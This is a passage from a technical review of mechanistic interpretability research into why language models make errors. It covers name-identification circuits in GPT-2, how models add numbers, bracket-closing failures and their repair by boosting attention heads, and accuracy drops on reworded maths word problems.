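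To change the information about the object, they also ran GPT-2 on a copy of each prompt with the object replaced by "snack". They then fed what the added heads had read at that word into the enlarged circuit, which was still processing the original prompt. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the suppression heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence on these prompts therefore passes through the suppression heads, but some does not.

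In a second mechanism, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which alters the keys that later heads use to look it up. Patching these altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching keys at other words reproduced none.

This is brittleness in the strict sense, because the object has no bearing on who receives it. The causal evidence covers only the errors that the enlarged circuit already reproduced. The circuit does not reproduce about a quarter of GPT-2's errors on the test set, and nobody has identified which property of a word such as "bone" disturbs the suppression heads. The swap inside the circuit also explains errors but does not correct them in GPT-2.

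Earlier work had suggested that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which the manual circuit's output differs most from GPT-2's, and many of these involved a kiss or a necklace. When Rachel gives a kiss to someone in a sentence about Brandon and Rachel, GPT-2 correctly prefers Brandon, while the circuit strongly prefers Rachel. Heads outside the circuit therefore help GPT-2 on some prompts and push it toward the wrong name on others. In *From Correlation to Cause*, replacing the places and objects hardly changed the right name's average lead, which is consistent with a failure confined to a small share of prompts.

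### A feature that goes with failure but does not cause it

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) studied failures on the same task without starting from a circuit. They ran 300 prompts through GPT-2 small, recorded 24,576 sparse autoencoder features at the input to layer 8, and looked for features that were more active when the model failed.

Feature 17,491, the one most strongly associated with failure, had an average activity of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. An automatic labelling system had described it as responding to cryptographic keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. An obvious explanation was that "keys" activates an encryption concept, which then disrupts the choice of name.

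Further tests did not support that explanation. When the researchers removed the feature from the activations, GPT-2 answered two of the 45 prompts correctly instead of three. A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the 100 features most strongly associated with it. When the researchers generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds, the keys prompts still failed at least 75% of the time, but a different feature ranked first in each set. The original feature was active on 42 failed and 3 successful prompts, and the keys prompts had the same numbers of failures and successes. The feature appears to respond to the word "keys", whether or not GPT-2 fails.

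The ablation doesn't rule out every internal cause. Several features could jointly produce the effect, or the damage could occur before layer 8, by which point two of the four suppression heads have acted.

The audit also used a different measure of failure. GPT-2 wrote freely, and a response failed if its first word was not the right name, which gave a failure rate of 20.3%. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names. GPT-2 might often continue "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house", which would count as a failure in the audit even if the model had not confused the names. The keys effect also doesn't explain errors on the usual prompts, because keys are not among the eight objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for a standard version of the dataset. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, however, describe their own eight objects as coming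 from the original task.

### Explaining an ability or a model's behaviour

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 performs the task, and for that purpose a circuit that omits occasional interference can be a good explanation. The circuit also helped them find new failures. It works by detecting repetition, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name too, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

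Someone diagnosing brittleness needs an account of the model's actual behaviour, including its errors. *MIB* uses one score to reward circuits for containing parts that help with the task, and another to measure any departure from the full model's average preference for the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the second score for explaining everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour. But this score averages over prompts, so it can hide errors that a circuit misses. For Gemma on the easier science questions, it was 0.039, where 0 is perfect, although the circuits missed many of the model's errors.

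The ablation method also determines what a circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues point out that mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the averaged prompts, such as the expectation that a name comes next. A circuit therefore has to account for that expectation under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. By the same reasoning, mean ablation removes whatever varies across the prompts, including the object, from the heads outside the circuit. If those heads pass on misleading information about a bone, the test removes it and the circuit's answer improves.

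In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine whether faithfulness is a good guide for choosing between circuits. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. On four language tasks, including the name task, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to produce the circuits. They argue that ablation gives the remaining parts inputs they would not receive in the intact model, so a circuit can score well by handling those inputs well. In 100 selected cases, they restored some of the original signals outside both circuits, and the faithfulness ranking reversed in 96.

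Their measure of the better circuit is also limited, because it too relies on ablation and pools errors with correct answers. They used 100 test prompts per task, and GPT-2 would be expected to get only about one wrong on the name task, so the manual circuit's 99% score there gives almost no information about errors.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection to error agreement, arguing that agreement on a single input is weak evidence that a circuit and a model compute the same thing. Adding connections may bring the circuit closer to the model overall while moving it further away on a particular prompt. Measuring agreement over hundreds of errors reduces this problem. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

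### What the larger circuit loses in simplicity

Each addition to a circuit makes it less useful as an explanation, and the full network reproduces every error without explaining any. The original circuit has 26 pairs of a head and a prompt position, while the enlarged one has 89. Among the circuits found automatically, the one that matched the most errors was also by far the largest, with about 16 times as many connections as the ACDC circuit.

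Counting heads may overstate the loss, because most of the recovered errors involve one further step, in which the object alters the suppression signal. However, the original rule gives the name GPT-2 should choose for any sentence of this form, while the added step does not yet predict which objects will lead to the wrong name. Finding that out requires running the circuit or the model.

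## Arithmetic and bracket matching in language models

Research on the name circuit in GPT-2 started from prompts that the model gets right and turned to its errors only later. Research on arithmetic also began with correct answers, but several studies went on to ask why the same models get other sums wrong. In most of these studies, the model has to give the answer straight after the equals sign, without writing out any steps. (Word problems, in which the phrasing can also mislead a model, come in the next section.)

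Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and all three did worse on larger numbers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these are not the accuracy rates of current systems.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic to individual neurons in four models and described Llama 3 8B in the most detail. They used prompts such as "226 – 68 =", in which each number is one token, and patched in activations from other prompts to see which components changed the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness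 of 0.96, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP blocks were enough to keep faithfulness high.

When the researchers plotted a neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt, they often found a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to a number of a certain size. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. The answer comes from many rules combined. For 226 − 68, the layer-24 neuron raises the logits of the correct answer, 158, and about thirty other numbers, and the model outputs 158 because neurons following many different rules raise its logit.

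To test this, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and fell less on other sums. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them.

On this account, a sum could fail because too few rules apply to it or because the rules that apply favour the right answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong answers had more applicable neurons on average, which is evidence against a shortage of rules. Those neurons also contributed less in total to the correct answer's logit when the model was wrong, which supports the second explanation. But the difference was small, and nobody intervened to see whether a larger contribution would correct the errors. The researchers had also located the circuit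 using only sums that the model gets right, so it may omit whatever favours the wrong answers, as the name circuit did.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way a model represents a number. They found that the activation for a number a is close to

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, and numbers that differ by T share the same position. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. The first term, a itself, grows steadily with the number. Together, the circles and the line form a generalised helix.

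Adding a number then amounts to rotating by its angle. For 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Their angles sum to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles sum to 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees, the position of 95. This method is called the Clock algorithm.

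Patching gives good causal evidence that GPT-J uses this helical representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then overwrote that number's activation. Inserting the real activation for the original number raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, but a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only up to 3.09. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. How blocks 14 to 18 combine the two helices is unknown. The researchers suspect that these blocks use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but could not isolate that step.

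The circles make some errors more likely than others. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model scores each candidate c for the sum 95 by adding up

cos(2π(c − 95)/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The right answer, 95, scores 4. The numbers 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they share its position on three circles and are only a tenth of a turn away on the fourth, while 96 scores 1.12 and 90 scores −0.05. The number 195 would also score 4, so the linear term has to rule it out. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then those that differ from 95 by ten.

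When GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. A failure to carry a one might explain the low answers, but they should then be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They suspect the step that converts the helix into an answer. GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of ten across the possible answers, and they also tilt towards smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low. This explanation fits the errors well, but the researchers did not test it by removing the tilt and checking whether errors became less common.

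### How accurately models represent numbers

Errors could also begin earlier, if the model represents the two numbers imprecisely. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this in models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. In eight models, the vectors for numbers shared the same set of 63 strongest frequencies. The researchers also trained a probe built from sine waves to identify which of 1,000 numbers a model was processing. In six models, its accuracy was above 90% in most tests and rarely below 80%, even for numbers it had not been trained on. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers.

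These figures are lower bounds, since a better probe might read the numbers more accurately. They suggest that most numbers reach the middle layers intact and that many errors therefore arise later. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that departures from the wave pattern in the input vectors explained some arithmetic errors, and that moving imprecise vectors closer to the pattern improved accuracy. Štefánik and colleagues also report fewer errors after strengthening the pattern inside models. These interventions are evidence that small imprecisions in the representations also cause some of the errors. The pattern is not quite universal, since the earlier study found that OLMo 2 32B departs from it.

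### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with a trained substitute made of 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. The graph describes the substitute, so conclusions drawn from it about Haiku are hypotheses until researchers test them by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

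For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 and a number ending in 6 feed a "lookup" feature for that combination, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95. The estimate does not need to be exact, because 95 is three away from 92 and the next closest number ending in 5, 85, is seven away.

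If the rough estimate dropped below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is off by ten but has the right last digit. A fault in the other path should change the last digit and leave the size about right. The Anthropic team deliberately caused errors of this second kind. Haiku answered 98 when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and 91 when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9. Both answers were about the right size, which supports the separation into two paths. But these errors were induced on a sum that Haiku gets right, so they do not establish that its ordinary mistakes arise in the same way.

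Asking the model does not reveal its method either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed the same two paths as before, but not this procedure. Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

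### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the models at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 needs some signal that such sums share, and the circle with period 10 provides one. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as waves with the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The narrow rules may therefore be how neurons read and build the helix, and Haiku's paths look like coarse and fine readings of the same kind of representation.

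The accounts conflict over whether the neurons together carry out one procedure. The Clock algorithm applies the same sequence of steps to every sum, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules in which wave-like features are only one part. Other rules may be involved, since a quarter of performance is unaccounted for and nobody has isolated the combining step. The answer may also differ between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J, and they found that the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They think the Llama model probably uses additional methods.

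How well the helix works also depends on the task. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of the relevant information than a general-purpose summary of the same size. Testing the Clock algorithm and the collection of rules on the same wrong answers would be a fairer comparison, since the Clock algorithm predicts errors of ten across many sums, while the collection of rules predicts failures on the particular sums where important neurons respond too weakly.

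### Bracket errors and competing components

Some language models that write usable code still make mistakes when closing brackets. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this error in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each prompt ended in an unfinished line such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. The models' vocabularies include single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the right one of the four.

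All seven models were at least 99% accurate when the line needed one or two brackets. The table gives their percentage accuracy on longer endings and the number of attention heads that were individually accurate at least 70% of the time.

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets | Heads accurate for one ending only | Heads accurate for several endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
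| GPT-2 Medium | 93 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98 | 87 | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100 | 83 | 23 | 4 |

Rai and colleagues scored each component by converting its output into logits and checking whether the correct token ranked highest among the four. They call a component's mechanism sound if it is accurate for more than one ending. One head in CodeLlama was almost perfect on all four endings, while the full model averaged 96%. That head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. Many other components raise the logits of right and wrong tokens together. For example, one CodeLlama neuron promotes three closing brackets when the line needs four, because its output vector favours both tokens.

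One proposed cause of these errors is that unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. In a hypothetical example where the right answer is four closing brackets, the reliable heads favour four over three by 2.0 logits, but the other components favour three over four by 3.0. The right answer is therefore 1.0 logit behind, and the model closes only three brackets. Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.6 raises their contribution to 3.2 logits, which puts the right answer 0.2 ahead.

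Rai and colleagues' repair method, RASTEER, ranks attention heads by how many endings they handle and how selectively they promote the right token, then multiplies the output of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100% on every ending, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. The researchers could not explain this exception.

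Choosing the heads by activation patching worked less well in the smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten RASTEER heads gave about 100% accuracy on four brackets. Also boosting five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions reduced this to 4%, which shows that amplifying a component can lower accuracy even if the component contributes to correct answers.

The repair did little harm to general programming ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, boosting 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9%, Pythia's from 10.4% to 11.0%, and Llama 2's from 11.6% to 17.1%. Boosting up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5%.

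The near-perfect bracket scores are less impressive because the test prompts used the same four lines of code as the prompts for choosing heads. Only the number inside the brackets differed, and it has no effect on how many brackets to close. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. Boosting reliable heads could also help a model whose correct signal is just weak, so turning down the unreliable components would test the proposed cause more directly.

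Boosting 30 heads chosen for arithmetic gave smaller gains. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication and from 25.4% to 31.7% on addition, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 82.3% to 84.3% on addition. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that the repair amplified attention heads, while MLP blocks perform most of the computation in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that adjusting activations can fully repair arithmetic, and suggest that a full repair may require changes to training or to the network's design.

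### Computing a sum and checking one

A model can also calculate a sum correctly and then accept a wrong answer to it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked them whether each solution was valid. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers, with a result from 10 to 19. In some solutions, the equation and the final answer disagreed, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others, the same wrong number appeared in both places.

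The researchers gave each model pairs of a wrong solution and a correct one, and counted a pair as a success only if the model judged both correctly. When the equation contained the error but the final answer was right, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on 60.5% of pairs and the other three models on 88% to 99%. When the wrong number appeared twice, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on only 12.4%, and the other models also had great difficulty. Yet all four models always gave the right result when they had to complete the equation themselves.

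Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgement to what they call consistency heads, in the lower and middle layers. These heads attend strongly from one number to the other when the two numbers' digits match. They compare the written numbers without checking either against the sum, so a repeated error looks like a correct solution. To test this, the researchers ran the models on prompts with repeated errors and replaced the activity of a few consistency heads with their activity on prompts with a single error. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching six heads was enough for the model to detect many more of the repeated errors. As a control, they patched six other heads chosen at random.

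In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could decode the correct result only in the higher layers, above the consistency heads, which is too late for those heads to use it. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers, so a head in layer 12 cannot use a result that first becomes available in layer 20, even if that result appears at an earlier word.

Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took the model's state in layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Success on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, without a marked loss on single errors. The other models improved too. Since every result in the study starts with 1, the state at the first digit probably carries the model's own prediction of the second digit, which the lower layers could compare with the written one. This is strong evidence for the proposed cause, but only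 for sums of two single digits and models with at most 3.8 billion weights.

### General rules, partial rules and stored answers

Most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe hold partial rules. Removing the neurons for a property, such as an even first number, impaired sums with that property more than others, which should not have happened if the model had stored each sum separately. In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from across its training, the rules accumulated gradually, and the model did not appear to start with a different method and replace it later. Even in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

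Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 is harder to classify. It stores the fact that such a sum ends in 5, but Haiku also uses it outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, a column of costs, and a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is the volume number plus 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This intervention is evidence that the feature transfers beyond written sums, at least to that citation. A memorised addition fact can therefore be part of a general ability, which may be why removing memorised material from a model can also damage its arithmetic, as a later section describes.

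Most of the accurate bracket heads work for only one ending, so they too apply only partial rules. CodeLlama's best head may apply a general rule, but it would need to be tested on deeper nesting and other kinds of code. The consistency heads apply a general rule by comparing the digits of the two numbers wherever they appear. They fail on repeated errors because the digits match even though the sum is wrong.

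## Maths problems reworded without changing their meaning

The previous section mostly covered bare arithmetic. In a word problem, a model must also work out which sums to do, and it usually writes out its steps before answering. Changing a character's name or writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5" doesn't change the steps needed, so a model that solves one version should solve the other.

### GSM-Symbolic

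Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made this kind of test well known with *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and turned each into a template whose names, objects and numbers can vary. They generated 50 variants of each question and tested 25 models. In a further set, they added to each problem a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

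| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

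### Objections to the reported drops

Chance would produce some of the variation in scores between sets of questions, according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability p, its score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new variants, which gives an expected standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, compared with an observed 3.4.

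The variants can also involve harder arithmetic. In one template, the original question had 62 toys, but the variants had between 100 and 500. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated from separate addition tests that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

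Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Only eight of the 20 showed a significant change, even before correction for testing many models. The numbers in the variants were larger overall, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

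The remaining drops seem to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities under a heading, which may have helped the model keep track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues regard these explanations as hypotheses that need testing inside the models.

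Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point. The lack of significance does not prove that the other 12 models are robust, because a comparison based on 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. Most models did better on the originals, but this is weak evidence of brittleness because they all answered the same 100 questions, and easier numbers in those questions would have raised all their scores together.

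The larger drops in accuracy from adding supposedly irrelevant clauses are harder to attribute to chance, but some of those clauses may have been relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original problems with added clauses were not public, so the researchers had Opus write 945 new ones. On the full set, accuracy fell by amounts similar to those reported in 2024. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 remove every problem in which a reasonable solver might use the added clause, which left 117. On these, accuracy fell by at most two points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

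The GPT-4o version was already available in 2024, so its better result must come from the questions rather than from progress in AI. But the filter may have removed the clauses that mislead models most, along with the ambiguous ones. When a second model was used as the filter, it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were again close to zero. Some of the original errors were clearly the model's fault. For example, one problem gave current prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated the bill at last year's prices.

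### Harder variants and newer models

Random variants can also miss a model's rarer failures. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched the GSM-Symbolic templates for difficult variants. They scored difficulty using the model's activations while it wrote its solution. Let h be the average activation about two-thirds of the way through the network, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the same quantity over 200 correct solutions to other variants of the problem. The score is

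(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

which is large when the model is in an unusual state for that problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer had a higher score than a correct one 80% of the time. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 highest-scoring variants and repeats. After six rounds, the model typically failed all the variants that the search had kept.

Accuracy on the variants explored by the search fell by 17.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and 9.0% for Qwen2.5 72B, compared with the original questions. On the same number of random variants, it fell by 9.7% and 2.2% respectively. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, dropping 2.3% under the search. Like other adversarial searches, this one does not show how often users would meet such failures. The search can also lead to harder numbers, so not every failure is an error in understanding the text. All the models date from 2024.

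*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models. It proposes a competition to predict from a model's internals whether its correct answers are robust. The organisers wrote templates for olympiad problems, which are far harder than school maths. When they rephrased one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. When they added typing errors to another, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. On a third, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 60% to 20% when they changed the names, and to 10% when they put the same mathematics in a different setting.

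These are selected examples, not averages, and four of the nine published drops come from Qwen3.5 on that one problem. All the percentages are multiples of ten, so each may be based on only ten attempts, in which case a fall from six correct answers to three could easily be chance. In two other examples, accuracy fell from 100% to 10%, but the organisers had made those problems unsolvable to test whether the models would detect it, so they don't count as rewordings. On the multiple-choice sets of Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy far less.

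### Three proposed types of failure

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) looks for an internal cause by comparing three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. The reworded version has different names in 341 pairs and a different number format in the other 336, such as "60 percent" for "60%". The paper counts a pair as a flip if the model solves the original but fails the reworded version.

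For 60 flips per model, they reran the reworded problem and patched in activations from the original, one layer at a time and only at the tokens where the two versions differed. The table shows the results and the share of flips that their best repair corrected.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | All flips | Reversed by patching | Best repair | Proposed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
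| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% | Distributed |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% | Localised |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% | Entangled |

Han and colleagues call a model's failures localised if patching reverses more than half of them, and suggest that the disturbance then passes through a narrow pathway. If patching reverses less than a tenth, they classify the failures by ablation, setting the output of one attention or MLP block at a time to zero and checking whether the answer becomes correct. They call the failures distributed if ablating attention blocks corrects more of them, and entangled if ablating MLP blocks does.

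They also used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the two versions produced different top tokens. In all three models, this layer was earlier on average for flips than for other pairs (9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral). This is correlational evidence that the disturbance starts sooner when it leads to an error.

### How much the flip rates overstate the damage

The flip rate leaves out pairs in which the model fails the original and solves the reworded version, so it can be high even if rewording does no harm on average. If a model solves each wording independently with probability p, it will flip on p(1 − p) of pairs, which is at most 25%, and just as many pairs will change in the opposite direction. The flip rates of Llama and Qwen for new names are within this range, and Mistral's is only slightly above it, so these models may be unstable without being worse at problems with new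 names. The rates for new number formats are too high to be explained this way.

Mistral's 63.1% is surprising for another reason, which is that flipping on that many pairs requires solving at least 63.1% of the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured lower accuracies on GSM8K, 39.7% for the version released before the one Han and colleagues used and 56.2% for the version released after it. An easier selection of problems or a different prompt could explain the gap. Some flips could also be scoring errors, for instance if a problem containing "5 dollars" leads the model to write its answer in a form that the scoring program parses incorrectly.

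### Whether the types describe the models or the method

Each type is based on one model, so its features can't be separated from that model's other peculiarities. The distinction between distributed and entangled failures also rests on very few problems. In Mistral, ablating an attention block corrected 27 of the 60 failures and ablating an MLP block corrected 21. In Qwen, the numbers were 24 and 29.

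Zero ablation can also correct an answer by accident, because of the unusual internal state it creates. Han and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if ablation worked at any layer. If zeroing a block had a 2% chance of producing the right answer, trying all 32 attention blocks in Mistral would succeed on 1 − 0.98³² = 48% of problems, close to the share the study found. Ablating the same blocks on problems the model already solves would help show how disruptive the method is.

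The patching results for Llama are stronger evidence. Accidental corrections are unlikely to explain them, because the same procedure corrected almost nothing in the other two models. But those near-zero results are puzzling, because patching every changed token in the first layers is almost the same as restoring the original words, which should usually restore the original answer.

One possible reason is that the tokens in the two versions do not line up. "$5" and "5 dollars" may split into different numbers of tokens, so that a patch puts activations in the wrong place. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) similarly warns that differences between GPT-2's activations on clean and altered text may reflect the new tokens rather than a change at matching positions.

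Another study suggests that patching works less well in some models than in others. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) examined GSM8K problems with typing errors, scanning errors and similar damage. As a check, they patched clean activations into all layers at once, which should restore nearly every correct answer. It restored 90% in Llama 3 8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5 7B and at most 65% in a later version of Mistral 7B. The researchers treat patching results as exploratory for models that score below 80% on this check. The two models below that threshold are the ones whose failures Han and colleagues could hardly reverse. This doesn't fully explain reversal rates of 0% and 5%, but the proposed types may partly reflect how well patching works in each model.

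### Layers that change most and layers that matter

Labiosa and colleagues wanted to know which layers are responsible for a failure, and they compared three ways of answering. They measured how much a layer changes by averaging its activations over all the tokens and calculating

1 − cos(clean average, damaged average),

which is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. To measure causal effect, they patched clean activations into that layer alone and counted how many failures it corrected. To measure how useful the layer is for repair, they trained small adapters, which add a learned adjustment to the network's weights, in groups of about five neighbouring layers.

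The table shows the rank correlations between these measures across the layers of each model. A value of −1 means that one measure always falls as the other rises.

| Model | Failures corrected by patching all layers | Change and patching | Change and adapters | Patching and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |
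| Mistral 7B | at most 65% | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |

In the two models that passed the check, the layers that changed most were usually not those where patching helped most. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only about three to five independent observations. After allowing for this, the negative correlation between how much a layer changed and how much patching it helped was still statistically significant in both models, but the correlations with the adapter results were not.

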